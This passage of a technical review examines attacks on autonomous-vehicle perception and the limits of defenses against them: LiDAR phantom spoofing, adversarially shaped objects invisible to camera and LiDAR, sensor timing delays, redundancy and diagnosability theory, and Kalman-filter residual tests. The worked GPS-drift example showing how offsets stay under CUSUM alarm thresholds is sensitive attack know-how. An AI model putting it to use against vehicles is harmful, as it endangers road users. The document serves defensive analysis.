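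The geometric checks did badly here. Hallyburton and colleagues found that CARLO, which counts pulses passing through a box, let through 92% to 100% of the successful attacks, depending on the detector. Few pulses pass through a phantom in the frustum because the real car blocks many of them. Sequential view fusion let through 90%. With the four fusion detectors, Shadow-Catcher let through 58% to 91% and also rejected 64% to 97% of real objects, compared with 6.9% in its original evaluation. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute the difference to the original team's use of hand-labeled boxes and tuning on the test data. However, they had to rebuild the check without the original code, so differences between the two versions may also have contributed.

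An earlier check called LIFE compares camera and LiDAR data directly. Hallyburton and colleagues did not run it but argue that it would fail too. LIFE's developers had acknowledged that it cannot detect fake points just behind a real object or very close to one.

The obvious remedy is to compare distances as well. With the camera above, a car 1.8 meters wide covers 52 pixels at 25 meters and 41 at 32 meters, so its size in the image gives a rough distance. But a van 2.3 meters wide also covers 52 pixels at 32 meters, and the software may not be able to distinguish the two. Radar measures distance directly, so comparing against it might expose a phantom that appears in both camera and LiDAR data, but none of the tested detectors used radar.

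Tracking did not stop the attack either. In one simulated sequence, ten forged detections over two seconds looked like a car accelerating toward the victim. Eight of them reached the tracker and passed its test for implausible jumps, and the tracker then predicted a collision in just over a second. In another sequence, five altered frames made the car ahead seem to pull away, which could lead adaptive cruise control to speed up. The physical experiments were much more limited, because the LiDAR and the spoofer both stood still. Sato and colleagues' later work on moving vehicles makes that limitation less reassuring than it was in 2021.

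### An object that both detectors miss

The frustum attack leaves a disagreement that a distance measurement could expose. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for an attack that leaves no disagreement. Late fusion relies on at least one sensor leading to the right answer, so they altered the shape of ordinary objects until both the camera detector and the LiDAR detector failed to recognize them.

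The attacks targeted Apollo and Autoware, two similar open platforms that run separate detectors and combine the results with hand-written rules. An attack counted as successful only if both detectors missed the object, in which case no rule for combining their results could recover it. Each object was inserted digitally into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 meters ahead of the car, which is about the braking distance at 25 miles an hour. The altered traffic cone and bench evaded both detectors in every scene, and a toy car large enough for a child to sit in evaded them in 91% to 97% of scenes.

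The changes moved each part of the surface by about 3.4 centimeters on average. Random changes of similar size fooled the detectors only 8% of the time, so an ordinary dented cone is unlikely to cause the same failure. The attackers knew the details of the detectors, but a shape designed for one pair of detectors still fooled another about 75% of the time.

| Test | Normal object | Altered object |
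|---|---|---|
| 75-centimeter cube on a real road, LiDAR only | Detected in 84 of 99 frames | Detected in 1 of 108 frames |
| Small-scale cone, real camera and LiDAR | Detected at 19 of 20 positions | Missed by both detectors at 18 of 20 positions |
| Cone in a driving simulator, Apollo in control | 0 crashes in 100 runs | 100 crashes in 100 runs |

These tests complement one another, but none used both sensors on a real car with a full-size object in front of it. The researchers lost access to their test vehicle, so they moved to a model road at about one-seventh scale. They also did not test detectors that fuse the sensor data with a neural network.

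A comparison of the two lists would find perfect agreement, because neither contains the cone. Both sensors captured the cone, which reflected laser pulses and appeared in the image, but the learned detectors missed it. A simpler check that flags any cluster of points standing above the road, without trying to identify the object, might still have found it, but would also flag harmless objects such as a drifting plastic bag.

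Cao and colleagues tested defenses that changed the detectors or their inputs. The best one reduced the attack's success rate to 66%, and the attack had not been adapted to it. They suggest adding radar, or more cameras and LiDARs in other positions, which would probably make it harder for an attacker to find a shape that fools the system. But an object's shape also affects its radar reflections, and those are often processed by learned models too.

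### Forging both sensors at once

In *Cross-Modal Phantom*, Khan and Hasan (2026) studied the opposite kind of false agreement, in which both sensors receive evidence of an object that does not exist. They altered 400 KITTI scenes, adding a phantom car to half and a phantom pedestrian to the rest, 20 to 40 meters ahead. Each phantom consisted of a picture pasted into the image and a cluster of LiDAR points that projected onto it. The detector reported 176 of the 200 cars and 166 of the 200 pedestrians, or 85.5% overall.

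They edited recorded data instead of running a physical attack, so their test assumes that an attacker has already forged both signals perfectly. On the road, the two forgeries would have to stay aligned as the victim's viewpoint changed and arrive within the same sensing cycle, and sunlight could wash out the one aimed at the camera. The 85.5% is the chance that the detector accepts a finished forgery, so we can infer little from it about how often a real attempt would work.

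It is also unclear whether the camera had any effect. Khan and Hasan describe an early-fusion system that attaches image features to each LiDAR point, but the detector they name is a pre-trained PointPillars, which normally reads only LiDAR. Hallyburton and colleagues list PointPillars among their LiDAR-only detectors. To use image features, it would need extra inputs and training on data that contains them. Khan and Hasan describe no such training and do not name the network that would supply the features.

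Khan and Hasan report no test with only one of the two forgeries, a simple control that would have shown whether the camera half of the attack mattered. If the detector had still accepted about 85% of the phantoms without the pasted pictures, the pictures would have contributed nothing. The result confirms that PointPillars accepts realistic clusters of points, which earlier spoofing research had already shown, but it is not good evidence that the attack defeats fusion.

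Khan and Hasan also call the detector's confidence alarmingly high. It averaged 0.75 for cars. For pedestrians, the average and the median were both 0.56, barely above the 0.5 that counted as a success. A slightly stricter threshold would therefore have removed half of the successful pedestrian phantoms, along with some real pedestrians.

A comparison between two sensors tests only whether they agree, so an attacker who can forge matching evidence in both will pass it. That argument doesn't depend on this experiment. A study of edited recordings can't show how hard such an attack is on a moving car, which remains an open question.

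### Sensors that fall out of step

Two sensors can also disagree because their data come from different moments. Cameras typically record 30 to 60 frames a second and LiDARs 10 to 20, so the software pairs each image with the scan whose timestamp is closest, within a set tolerance. If a timestamp is wrong, the software may pair a new image with an old scan. In a tenth of a second, a pedestrian doesn't move far, but a car crossing the road at 10 meters per second moves one meter. If the car is 20 meters away, that shifts it by 36 pixels in the image from the camera described above.

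*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) measured how such delays affect fused detectors. The attacks changed only the timing of the images and scans. The table shows average precision for cars, in percent.

| Delay | MVXNet on KITTI | BEVFusion on nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Camera late by one frame | 84.1 | 82.2 |
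| LiDAR late by one frame | 9.7 | 30.5 |
| Both late by one frame | 9.7 | 9.6 |

Both detectors depend far more on the LiDAR than on the camera. Even when their scores collapsed, they still detected many cars but placed the boxes where the cars had been a moment earlier. If a box 4.2 meters long is one meter out of place, it overlaps with the correct one by only 62%, and KITTI's usual test for cars requires 70%. An error of one meter can still matter at a junction, but it is much less serious than a missing car. Oddly, BEVFusion did no worse with a delay of five frames than with one, which suggests that these figures may partly reflect the test setup.

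An earlier version of Shahriar and colleagues' paper shows how fusion can hide a disagreement between sensors. When they delayed the LiDAR, the fused detector reported a pedestrian who was no longer in the camera image. When they delayed the camera instead, it missed a pedestrian who was still in the image. The detector followed the LiDAR both times, and its output didn't show that the camera data disagreed. Zhang and colleagues account for this in their graphs of how errors spread, where a sensor's error gets through fusion only if it dominates the other data.

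The tested tracker relied more on the camera than on the other sensor. Delaying the camera by three frames reduced the tracker's accuracy score from 82.1 to 22.1. Delaying both sensors by five frames reduced it by only 1.4%, even though all the data were then about half a second old. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 meters in that time. Comparing the sensors can't reveal a shared delay, so the software also needs a trustworthy clock.

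Shahriar and colleagues built a detector for these attacks that restores an explicit comparison between sensors to early fusion. A network converts images and scans into a common numerical form, in which an image and a scan of the same scene are similar. The detector compares each of the last three images with each of the last three scans, and flags the resulting 3 × 3 table of similarities if it looks unusual compared with normal driving. Its AUC was 0.97 to 0.99 for constant delays and 0.88 to 0.92 for random ones. The researchers do not report a detection rate at a low false alarm rate, and an AUC of 0.88 would almost certainly mean too many false alarms for a car.

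Shahriar and colleagues use the table only to raise an alarm, but it could also help identify which sensor is late. If the newest scan matches the previous image better than the current one, the scan is probably out of date, because sensor data can arrive late but not early.

Causing these delays on purpose is harder than aiming a light or a laser at the car, because it requires access to the car's internal network. The team showed the effect on a network of small computers and in a simulator, where old LiDAR data led to a head-on collision in one case and braking for a car that had already passed in another. They did not test a real vehicle. Smaller delays also occur without an attacker, and authenticated timestamps and message counters would help catch many delays, whether deliberate or accidental.

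### Does a second sensor make a car safer?

Tesla and Waymo, rivals in driverless taxis, disagree about whether more kinds of sensors help. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses LiDAR and radar. Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025), an openly hostile article, quotes an August 2025 post in which Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued that extra sensors reduce safety. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" Musk asked, adding that Tesla had turned off its radars to make its cars safer.

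Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan* recounts a 2019 event at which Tesla's Elon Musk called LiDAR expensive and unnecessary. Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's head of AI, argued that people drive by sight and have designed roads, signs and traffic lights to suit it. Cheap cameras also let Tesla put its hardware in far more cars and collect far more training data.

Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* reports on an August 2026 talk by Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive. He accepted that cameras alone could be enough to assist human drivers or roughly match them, but argued that the safety of camera-only systems stops improving too early for a fully driverless car. He said the different kinds of sensors are "not backups to each other" and together give a far better view than any one alone.

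Musk's question is a good one because a disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong, but often not which sensor is wrong. If the LiDAR detector reports an obstacle and the camera detector doesn't, the LiDAR detector may have reported a phantom, or the camera detector may have missed a pedestrian in dark clothes. The next section discusses how many sensors it would take to identify the one at fault.

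Removing the LiDAR doesn't answer the question, though. If the camera was right, the car has avoided a false alarm. If it was wrong, the error is still there and the car has lost the evidence of it. A car can still slow down without knowing which sensor failed, at a cost that depends on the rule it follows. Suppose each sensor's detector misses 2% of obstacles and reports three nonexistent ones an hour, independently of the other:

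| Rule | Obstacles missed | False alarms per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Use one sensor | 2% | 3 |
| Brake if either detector reports an obstacle | 0.04% | 6 |
| Brake only if both do | 4% | Almost none |

Neither two-sensor rule is better than one sensor in both columns. If the second sensor were much worse than the first, with 60 false alarms an hour, braking whenever either sensor raised an alarm would make the car nearly undrivable. This is the strongest version of Musk's argument. It fits a private message from 2021, reported by Electrek, in which Musk wrote that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that no such radar existed. His argument is more an objection to poor radar than to a second sensor. Electrek points out that such radars did exist and that Waymo now uses six per car, but concedes that badly fused data can make driving harder.

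The braking rule also determines how many sensors an attacker has to fool. If the car brakes when either detector reports an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by forging one sensor's data, but hiding a real obstacle means fooling both detectors, as the altered cone did. If the car brakes only when both detectors agree, the attacker has to forge an obstacle in both sensors' data to stop it, but only has to hide a real one from one detector to keep it from braking.

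Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur quoted by Electrek, replies to Musk that fusion combines uncertain measurements into a better estimate rather than choosing one sensor over another. That is right for ordinary noise. If a camera puts a car at 22 meters with a typical error of 2 meters, and a LiDAR puts it at 20 meters with a typical error of 0.1 meters, the standard weighted average is 20.005 meters. But if someone forges the LiDAR reading as 8 meters, the average becomes 8.03 meters, because the formula still gives the LiDAR far more weight. The 14-meter gap between the readings is seven times the camera's typical error, so software that checked the gap before averaging could raise an alarm, but it would still need a way to determine which reading, if either, was correct.

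Dolgov's argument is mainly about preventing errors. A camera can read a traffic light, a LiDAR can measure distance in the dark, and radar works in fog. But two sensors can check each other only on what they both measure, such as whether something solid is ahead and how far away it is. Neither LiDAR nor radar can detect a traffic light's color, so comparing their data with the camera's won't reveal that the camera misread the light.

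In that overlap, Waymo's sensors act partly as backups. In the same talk, Dolgov said that having several kinds of sensor protects against physical failures such as a leaf covering a camera. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) reports that Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, called LiDAR and radar "an additional safety net". Thirumalai showed recordings in which LiDAR detected people about to step into the road whom the cameras had missed. These cases show that a second sensor can help, but because Waymo chose them, they don't show how often it helps or how often the extra sensors cause needless braking.

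Crash records are also inconclusive. Miller describes a federal investigation, opened in October 2024, into four Tesla crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, including one that killed a pedestrian. LiDAR or radar could plausibly have helped in those conditions. Miller also cites a fatal crash in March 2019, when a Tesla's vision system failed to detect a white trailer against a bright sky. But Tesla didn't start removing radar from its cars until 2021, so that car probably crashed despite having radar, which helps only if the software acts on its measurements.

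Thirumalai told Mathews that the lack of comparable safety data rules out a statistical comparison between Waymo and other systems. Even with such data, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the sensors, because the two companies' cars also differ in maps, software and service areas. A fairer test would run the same car's software on the same recordings with and without each sensor, and count the obstacles it misses and the times it brakes unnecessarily.

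### Checks between vehicles

Another car can provide a view that no sensor on the first car has. A phantom that appears right behind a real car from the first car's position won't line up with it when viewed from the side of the road, and a second vehicle may see a pedestrian hidden behind a truck. Such a check requires more trust than one inside a single car. A digital signature can prove which device sent a message, but not that its list of objects is correct, since a properly certified car may have faulty sensors or a dishonest owner. Both cars also need accurate clocks, positions and headings. An error of 1° in the sender's heading moves an object 50 meters away by almost 0.9 meters. The receiver has to know which areas the sender could see, or it might treat the lack of a report about a hidden pedestrian as evidence that the road is empty. If it uses a majority vote, it must also verify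 that five messages come from five cars and not from one attacker with five identities. Even when no sender is dishonest, two cars running the same detectors could make the same mistake, such as missing the altered traffic cone.

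## How much redundancy detection and correction require

When a car's LiDAR and camera detectors disagree, the software can't tell from that alone which one is wrong. Sometimes a system can respond safely without identifying the fault. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a railway system around Gothenburg, Sweden, that ran two control programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. A stopped train is safe whichever program failed. A car on a busy highway has no equally safe default, so it often has to work out which detector to trust.

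A third detector, such as one that uses radar, can break the tie. If two of the three report an obstacle, the software can accept their answer and treat the other detector as faulty. The vote is right as long as no more than one detector is wrong. In the 1960s, computer engineers worked out what it takes to identify more than one fault.

### How many faults the tests can identify

Preparata, Metze and Chien modeled a computer whose processors test one another. A test result is always correct if the processor doing the testing is healthy, but could be anything if it is faulty. A system is t-diagnosable if the test results always identify every faulty processor, as long as no more than t are faulty.

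Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2020), in *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems*, applied this model to self-driving cars. A t-diagnosable system has to meet two simple conditions:

- It has at least 2t + 1 units.
- At least t other units test each unit.

Identifying one fault therefore takes three units, and identifying two takes five. With fewer, there could be as many faulty units as healthy ones, and the faulty units could produce equally coherent results. The second condition matters because a unit with fewer than t testers could be faulty at the same time as all of them, which would leave no reliable evidence about it. These two conditions are not sufficient without a third, which requires large groups of units to test enough units outside the group.

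Antonante and colleagues illustrate the problem with five processors in a ring, where A tests B, B tests C, and so on until E tests A. Five processors could be enough to identify two faults, but each processor in the ring has only one tester, so the ring can identify only one fault. Suppose E's test of A fails, B's test of C fails, and the other three tests pass. A and C could be faulty, in which case both failed tests are correct. The same results could also occur if A and B are faulty, because A's test could wrongly pass B and B's test could wrongly fail C.

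Each possible explanation is a consistent fault set, a group of at most t units whose failure would account for all the results. Diagnosis can fail when faulty units agree with each other. If the camera and LiDAR detectors both miss an overturned truck that the radar reports, the radar is the only single unit whose failure would explain the results, so the software would discard the one correct detection. The camera and LiDAR detectors are both at fault, and three units are too few to reliably identify two faults.

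### Diagnostic graphs

Processors in the original model all do the same computation, while a car's perception modules produce different outputs at different rates. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) handles this with a diagnostic graph, which links each test to the failures that could affect its result. The graph doesn't need to represent how a module works internally.

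They built one for obstacle detection in Apollo. The system has four modules: a camera detector, a LiDAR detector, a radar detector, and a fusion module that combines their results. Each module outputs a list of obstacles, which can have three kinds of failure: a missing or phantom object, an object more than 2.5 meters out of place, or an object with the wrong label. Each module can also fail, which makes 16 possible failures in total.

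Eighteen tests compare the lists in pairs, with a separate test for each type of error. They cover only the area near the road that both sensors can see. The test for missing and phantom objects compares the number of objects in the two lists. If the camera list contains a phantom but omits a real pedestrian, the errors cancel out and this test passes. The position test may still fail, because it could pair the phantom with the pedestrian in the other list.

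The simplest way to find faults from the test results is to search for the smallest set of faults that explains every failed test. Suppose the camera list disagrees with each of the other three lists, which agree among themselves. A fault in the camera list alone explains all three failed tests, but if the camera list is correct, the other three must all be wrong. The smallest set therefore contains the camera list and, because a faulty list has to come from a faulty module, the camera detector. The search doesn't use tests that pass, since a test can pass even when something is wrong.

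A probabilistic version, called a factor graph, also uses the passed tests. Each test has a detection rate and a false alarm rate for each failure it covers. To get the probability that the test passes, the software multiplies together

*(1 − detection rate) for each failure that is present, and (1 − false alarm rate) for each that is absent*

With a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a test that compares the camera and LiDAR lists passes 90% of the time when both are correct, 9.5% when one is wrong and 1% when both are wrong. The software combines these probabilities with each module's failure rate and looks for the most likely set of faults.

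The 1% is unrealistic when both detectors miss the same pedestrian, because the two lists then contain the same number of objects and the test will almost certainly pass. The formula treats a second fault as another chance to notice a problem, but the second fault can hide the first. The framework allows other formulas that could represent this, but someone would have to supply or learn the probability of shared errors.

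The third version uses a graph neural network. Each failure and each test result is a node with a short list of numbers. The network repeatedly updates each node's numbers using those of its neighbors, then predicts which failures are present. It learns to do this from labeled examples.

### Results in the Apollo simulator

Antonante and colleagues ran Apollo through ten kinds of simulated scene, including an overturned truck, a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck, and two turkeys in the road. They compared their methods with two simple rules on 165 snapshots. One rule marks every output involved in a failed test as faulty. The other ranks outputs by reliability (radar, fusion, LiDAR, then camera) and marks only the lower-ranked output in a failed test as faulty.

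| Method | Accuracy, lists | Accuracy, modules | Accuracy, overall | Average runtime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 96.7% | 83.0% | 93.3% | 0.8 ms |
| Best graph neural network | 96.5% | 82.0% | 92.8% | 0.6 ms |
| Smallest fault set | 93.7% | 83.2% | 91.1% | 3.3 ms |
| Blame the lower-ranked output | 94.6% | 85.6% | 92.4% | 0.1 ms |
| Blame every output involved | 89.1% | 72.1% | 84.8% | 0.1 ms |

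These accuracies count every failure that a method correctly reported as absent. The factor graph found only about 67% of the faults that were present, and about 85% of the faults it reported were real. The training and test snapshots also came from the same kinds of scene, so the table gives little evidence of how the methods perform in unfamiliar ones.

The fixed ranking came within one percentage point of the factor graph overall and did better on modules. It works when the least reliable sensor usually causes the problem, as in these simulations. But if someone added a fake object to the LiDAR data, the ranking would wrongly identify the camera as faulty because it did not detect the object.

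The cruder methods were better at detecting that something was wrong. Both simple rules and the smallest-fault-set search were right about 89% of the snapshots, compared with 77% for the factor graph, which can treat a failed test as a false alarm. Antonante and colleagues recommend a simple rule for detection and the factor graph for identification.

They then tested the factor graph on a new scene, in which a deer crosses the road. The camera detector missed the deer, but the radar detected it. The monitor raised its first alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Over ten runs in different light and weather, the average warning time was 7.54 seconds, with no false alarms. The monitor didn't control the brakes, so these runs measured how much time was available, not whether the car would have used it well.

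In the first run, the alarm stopped for a while as the car approached the deer. The deer had left the radar's field of view, and the camera and LiDAR detectors both missed it, so their detection lists matched and no test failed.

Diagnosability helps explain this gap. A missed obstacle counts as two faults in this graph, one in the list and one in the module. If a test always fails when either list is wrong, the graph is guaranteed to identify up to five faults. If a test may pass when both lists are wrong, the limit is three. One detector missing the deer is within that limit, but two detectors missing it makes four faults. Even with all four lists available, two against two is a tie. The easiest tests to build may also pass when only one list is wrong. With those tests, the monitor can still be right, but it is not guaranteed to identify even one fault.

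### When one fault causes another

In a revised version of their earlier paper, Antonante, Spivak and Carlone (2021) tested a non-probabilistic monitor on a scene modeled on a real crash in Taiwan, in which a Tesla hit an overturned truck. The Apollo driving software failed to detect the truck in 70% of the runs with one, causing 14 collisions. Depending on the conditions, 92% to 100% of the monitor's most serious alarms correctly warned of a collision, on average 3.7 to 4.2 seconds ahead. Rain caused the most false alarms, because Apollo sometimes mistook wet road for an obstacle.

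The same monitor did much worse at identifying faults in Apollo's localization. The team corrupted satellite positioning data at random for 0.1 to 0.4 seconds at a time. The monitor always detected a problem, but it identified the faulty components only 46% of the time. The system had enough redundancy to identify one fault, but there were two, because the bad positioning data also corrupted the fused estimate of the car's position.

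Without comparisons over time, the monitor never identified the faulty components. Adding these comparisons can't reduce diagnosability, and in the obstacle detection system it raised diagnosability from one fault to two. However, each run of a module counts separately in the graph, so a camera detector that fails in two consecutive frames already accounts for two faults. The higher limit therefore doesn't necessarily help if a second detector is also broken.

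None of these experiments included an attacker. The obstacle detection failures were Apollo's own mistakes in simulated scenes, and the positioning errors were random. A monitor that relies on failure rates learned this way could be wrong under attack, because an attacker can deliberately cause combinations of failures that are normally rare, as when the camera and LiDAR detectors both missed the altered traffic cone.

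### Why correction takes twice as much redundancy

For sensors that report numbers instead of lists of objects, control theory gives a more exact answer. The state of a vehicle is the set of numbers that describe its motion, such as position and speed. The state is observable if measurements over time are enough to determine it. In a linear system, each measurement and each number in the next state is a weighted sum of the numbers in the current state and known inputs.

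In *On Redundant Observability*, Lee, Shim and Eun (2018) prove that, without noise, such a system can detect errors in any q sensors if the state stays observable after removing any q of them. It can correct those errors if the state stays observable after removing any 2q. Other researchers call this property sparse observability.

The factor of two comes from comparing two possible explanations. Suppose two states could each explain the readings if q sensors were corrupted. Each state matches all but q of the sensors, so all but at most 2q sensors match both states. If those sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same.

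For example, if three sensors each measure the distance to the car ahead, any one of them is enough to determine it. Comparing their readings can therefore detect errors in up to two sensors but correct an error in only one. If the readings are 20, 20 and 8 meters and at most one is corrupted, the distance is 20 meters. If two might be corrupted, the distance could also be 8 meters.

The number of sensors can overstate how many errors a system can correct when the sensors measure different things. Suppose a vehicle has two satellite receivers and three wheel-speed sensors, and its starting position is unknown. It can still determine its position and speed after losing either receiver, so it can detect one corrupted sensor. But if both receivers are removed, the wheel speeds alone can't determine its position, so these five sensors can't guarantee correction of one error.

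Real sensors are noisy, which weakens both guarantees. A forged error about the size of the noise can go undetected. Lee and colleagues prove an upper limit on the resulting error in the estimated state, but the limit grows with the noise and depends on how well the remaining sensors determine the state.

*Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (2013) states that no method can always recover the correct state if half or more of the sensors are corrupted. Liu (2025), in *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks*, calls the usual conditions too conservative. If the state is observable after removing any s sensors, where s is the number corrupted, the correct state must be on a finite list of candidates. In one of Liu's examples, an attacker corrupts two of three sensors and the list has three candidates, one of them correct.

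Correcting the error also requires picking the true state from the list of candidates. Liu proposes searching for a candidate that appears more than once and argues that an attacker would find this very hard to prevent. But a repeated candidate can be false. If each of five sensors can determine the state alone and an attacker makes three of them agree on the same false state, that state appears three times and the true one twice.

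A list of plausible states can still be useful. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) proposes choosing actions that keep the system safe in all of them. If the car ahead might be 8 or 20 meters away, the driving software can leave enough room for 8. But making the list can be slow because the software may have to try every combination of corrupted sensors. With 5 corrupted sensors out of 20, there are 15,504 combinations.

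### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

All these results assume a maximum number of faults. Whether that maximum is realistic depends on how often several units fail together. Suppose each detector misses one obstacle in 10,000. If two detectors fail independently, both miss one obstacle in 100 million. If 1% of the misses have a cause that affects both detectors, such as a shape missing from all the training data, both miss about one obstacle in a million, which is 100 times as many.

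| System | Independent misses | 1% of misses shared by all detectors |
|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two detectors, both miss | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1 million |
| Three detectors, at least two miss | About 1 in 33 million | About 1 in 1 million |
| Three detectors, all miss | 1 in 1 trillion | About 1 in 1 million |

The second detector still helps a great deal, but the third adds almost nothing unless it avoids the cause of misses that the first two share. The rate of joint misses is also hard to measure. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million independent cases with no joint misses.

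Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with ordinary software. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a possible missile. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before the researchers ran it on one million random inputs and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

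The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight programs failed at once. With independent failures at the reported rates, fewer than one in a billion experiments of this size would include such an input.

Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem even when they work separately. When asked which parts were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers. The experiment shows that developing programs separately is not enough to make their failures independent, but it covered one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so its failure rates don't carry over to object detectors. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version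 programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with the method again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce. If the same model writes all the versions, they may well share even more mistakes than the students' programs did.

### Two frozen sensors against one

XL Airways Germany Flight 888T shows how a shared cause can make a vote among three sensors fail. The aircraft, an Airbus A320, had three conventional sensors with no learned perception. Each measured the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the flight computers normally limit it.

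FlightGlobal reports that a maintenance company rinsed the aircraft with water three days before the flight without protecting the sensors. Water got into at least two of them and froze at cruising altitude. According to Albright's case study of the accident, the two sensors stuck at almost identical values for the rest of the flight. They outvoted the third, and the protection against stalling didn't work.

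On November 27, 2008, the crew slowed the aircraft at low altitude to demonstrate that protection, unaware that ice had blocked the sensors. The aircraft stalled and crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan, France, killing all seven people on board. The Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the French investigation also lists the crew's lack of training and experience in such test flights as a factor.

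Three sensors are enough to identify one fault, but a single rinse had caused two. Two sensors also failed together on an Airbus A321 near Pamplona, Spain, in November 2014, with the opposite effect. Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014* reports that the incorrect sensors gave an angle of 4.5° when the limit was 4.2°, so the protection pushed the nose down. The third sensor was working, but the computer rejected it because it was programmed to treat two similar values as correct. *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* describes how the protection switched off only after the crew turned off one of the units supplying the frozen data. European regulators then issued an emergency directive with a new procedure for crews.

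An aircraft that slows down in level flight needs a larger angle of attack to stay up, but the readings from the frozen sensors on Flight 888T barely changed. To detect this mismatch, the software would have to compare the readings with the aircraft's motion, because a vote only compares simultaneous readings with each other.

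## Checking position against a model of the vehicle's motion

A motion model can catch errors like the frozen readings on Flight 888T by predicting each new reading from the vehicle's last known state and what it has done since. Engineers mostly use this to check position, because a vehicle can't move instantly from one place to another. A car driving at 50 km/h is about 1.4 meters farther along its lane a tenth of a second later, so a satellite receiver that suddenly places it in the next street must be wrong. But an attacker can shift the reported position gradually, by amounts that look like ordinary noise.

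### Predict, compare, correct

The Kalman filter, which trackers use to follow other road users, can also estimate the vehicle's own position. It moves the last estimate forward according to the measured acceleration and rotation, compares this prediction with a new position measurement, and corrects it by a fraction of the difference:

*residual = measured position − predicted position*

*new estimate = predicted position + gain × residual*

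The gain depends on how uncertain the prediction and the measurement are. The filter expresses each uncertainty as a variance, the square of the typical error:

*gain = variance of prediction / (variance of prediction + variance of measurement)*

If the prediction is typically off by 0.34 meters and the satellite reading by 0.68, the gain is 0.2, so the estimate moves a fifth of the way toward the reading. Real filters use matrices to do this for position, velocity and orientation together.

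Learned perception can supply some of these measurements. Zhang and colleagues describe robots and drones that combine wheel and motion sensors with visual odometry, which estimates the vehicle's movement from changes in the camera image. Self-driving cars often match LiDAR scans or camera images to a detailed map. Some of these methods use trained networks and others use only geometry, but the filter treats each result as another measurement with its own uncertainty. A residual test can therefore flag a learned model's mistake in the same way it flags a forged satellite position.

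### Testing the size and persistence of the residual

The chi-square test checks whether a single residual is too large to be noise:

*test value = residual² / (variance of prediction + variance of measurement)*

*Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won et al., 2020) gives 3.841 as the usual limit. If the noise follows a bell curve of the expected width, 5% of genuine readings exceed this limit. With the uncertainties above, the limit corresponds to a residual of about 1.5 meters. The filter ignores readings that exceed it or gives them less weight.

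Apollo takes one satellite reading a second, so this limit would reject about 180 genuine readings an hour. That does little harm when the filter waits for the next reading, but it would be far too many false alarms for a test that stops the car.

A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, looks for residuals that stay large. After each reading it updates a running total:

*new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + size of residual − allowance)*

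The check raises an alarm when the sum exceeds a threshold. The designer sets the allowance somewhat above the residual's average size in normal driving, so the sum keeps falling back to zero.

### A slow drift

Suppose a forged satellite position always lies 1.4 meters to the left of the filter's prediction. With a gain of 0.2, each update moves the estimate 0.28 meters to the left. The next prediction starts from the shifted estimate, so the next forged position can be farther left and still only 1.4 meters from the prediction. After ten updates the estimate is wrong by 2.8 meters, but no residual has reached the 1.5-meter limit. The car steers right to correct an error that doesn't exist, and may leave its lane.

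The table shows how a CUSUM with an allowance of 1 meter and a threshold of 2 meters responds to this drift and to slower ones. The calculations exclude noise and corrections from other sensors.

| Offset from each prediction | Shift per update | Updates until the alarm | Total shift by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 m | 0.28 m | 6 | 1.68 m |
| 1.2 m | 0.24 m | 11 | 2.64 m |
| 1.1 m | 0.22 m | 21 | 4.62 m |
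| 1.0 m or less | Up to 0.20 m | No alarm | No limit |

The smaller offsets move the estimate farther before the alarm because the sum grows much more slowly, while each update shifts the estimate by almost the same amount. With a 1-meter offset, the sum stays at zero and the estimate moves 12 meters in a minute.

A lower allowance would catch some of these drifts. But if it were lower than the average size of a normal residual, which is about 0.6 meters with the uncertainties above, the sum would keep growing in normal driving.

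This version of the test ignores direction, which is part of the problem. Noise pushes the residual left about as often as right, while a drift always pushes it the same way. Keeping separate sums for left and right would make a smaller allowance possible, but a slightly misaligned sensor could then cause false alarms. The published detectors described below all add up the residual's size and ignore its direction.

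### When the filter gives forged readings too much weight

Other sensors normally limit such drift. Apollo receives five positions from LiDAR map matching between consecutive satellite readings. If each one reduced the position error by a fifth, the error in the 1.4-meter example would level off at about 0.4 meters.

Shen and colleagues tested how well this protection works by searching for the forged positions that would push Apollo's estimate farthest sideways in ten seconds. With artificial, noise-free data, they never moved it more than 0.076 meters. With data from a real drive, the error stayed below 0.9 meters, the amount that would take a car off a narrow local road, in 76% of the ten-second windows. But in 14% of the windows, the error grew exponentially and exceeded 2 meters.

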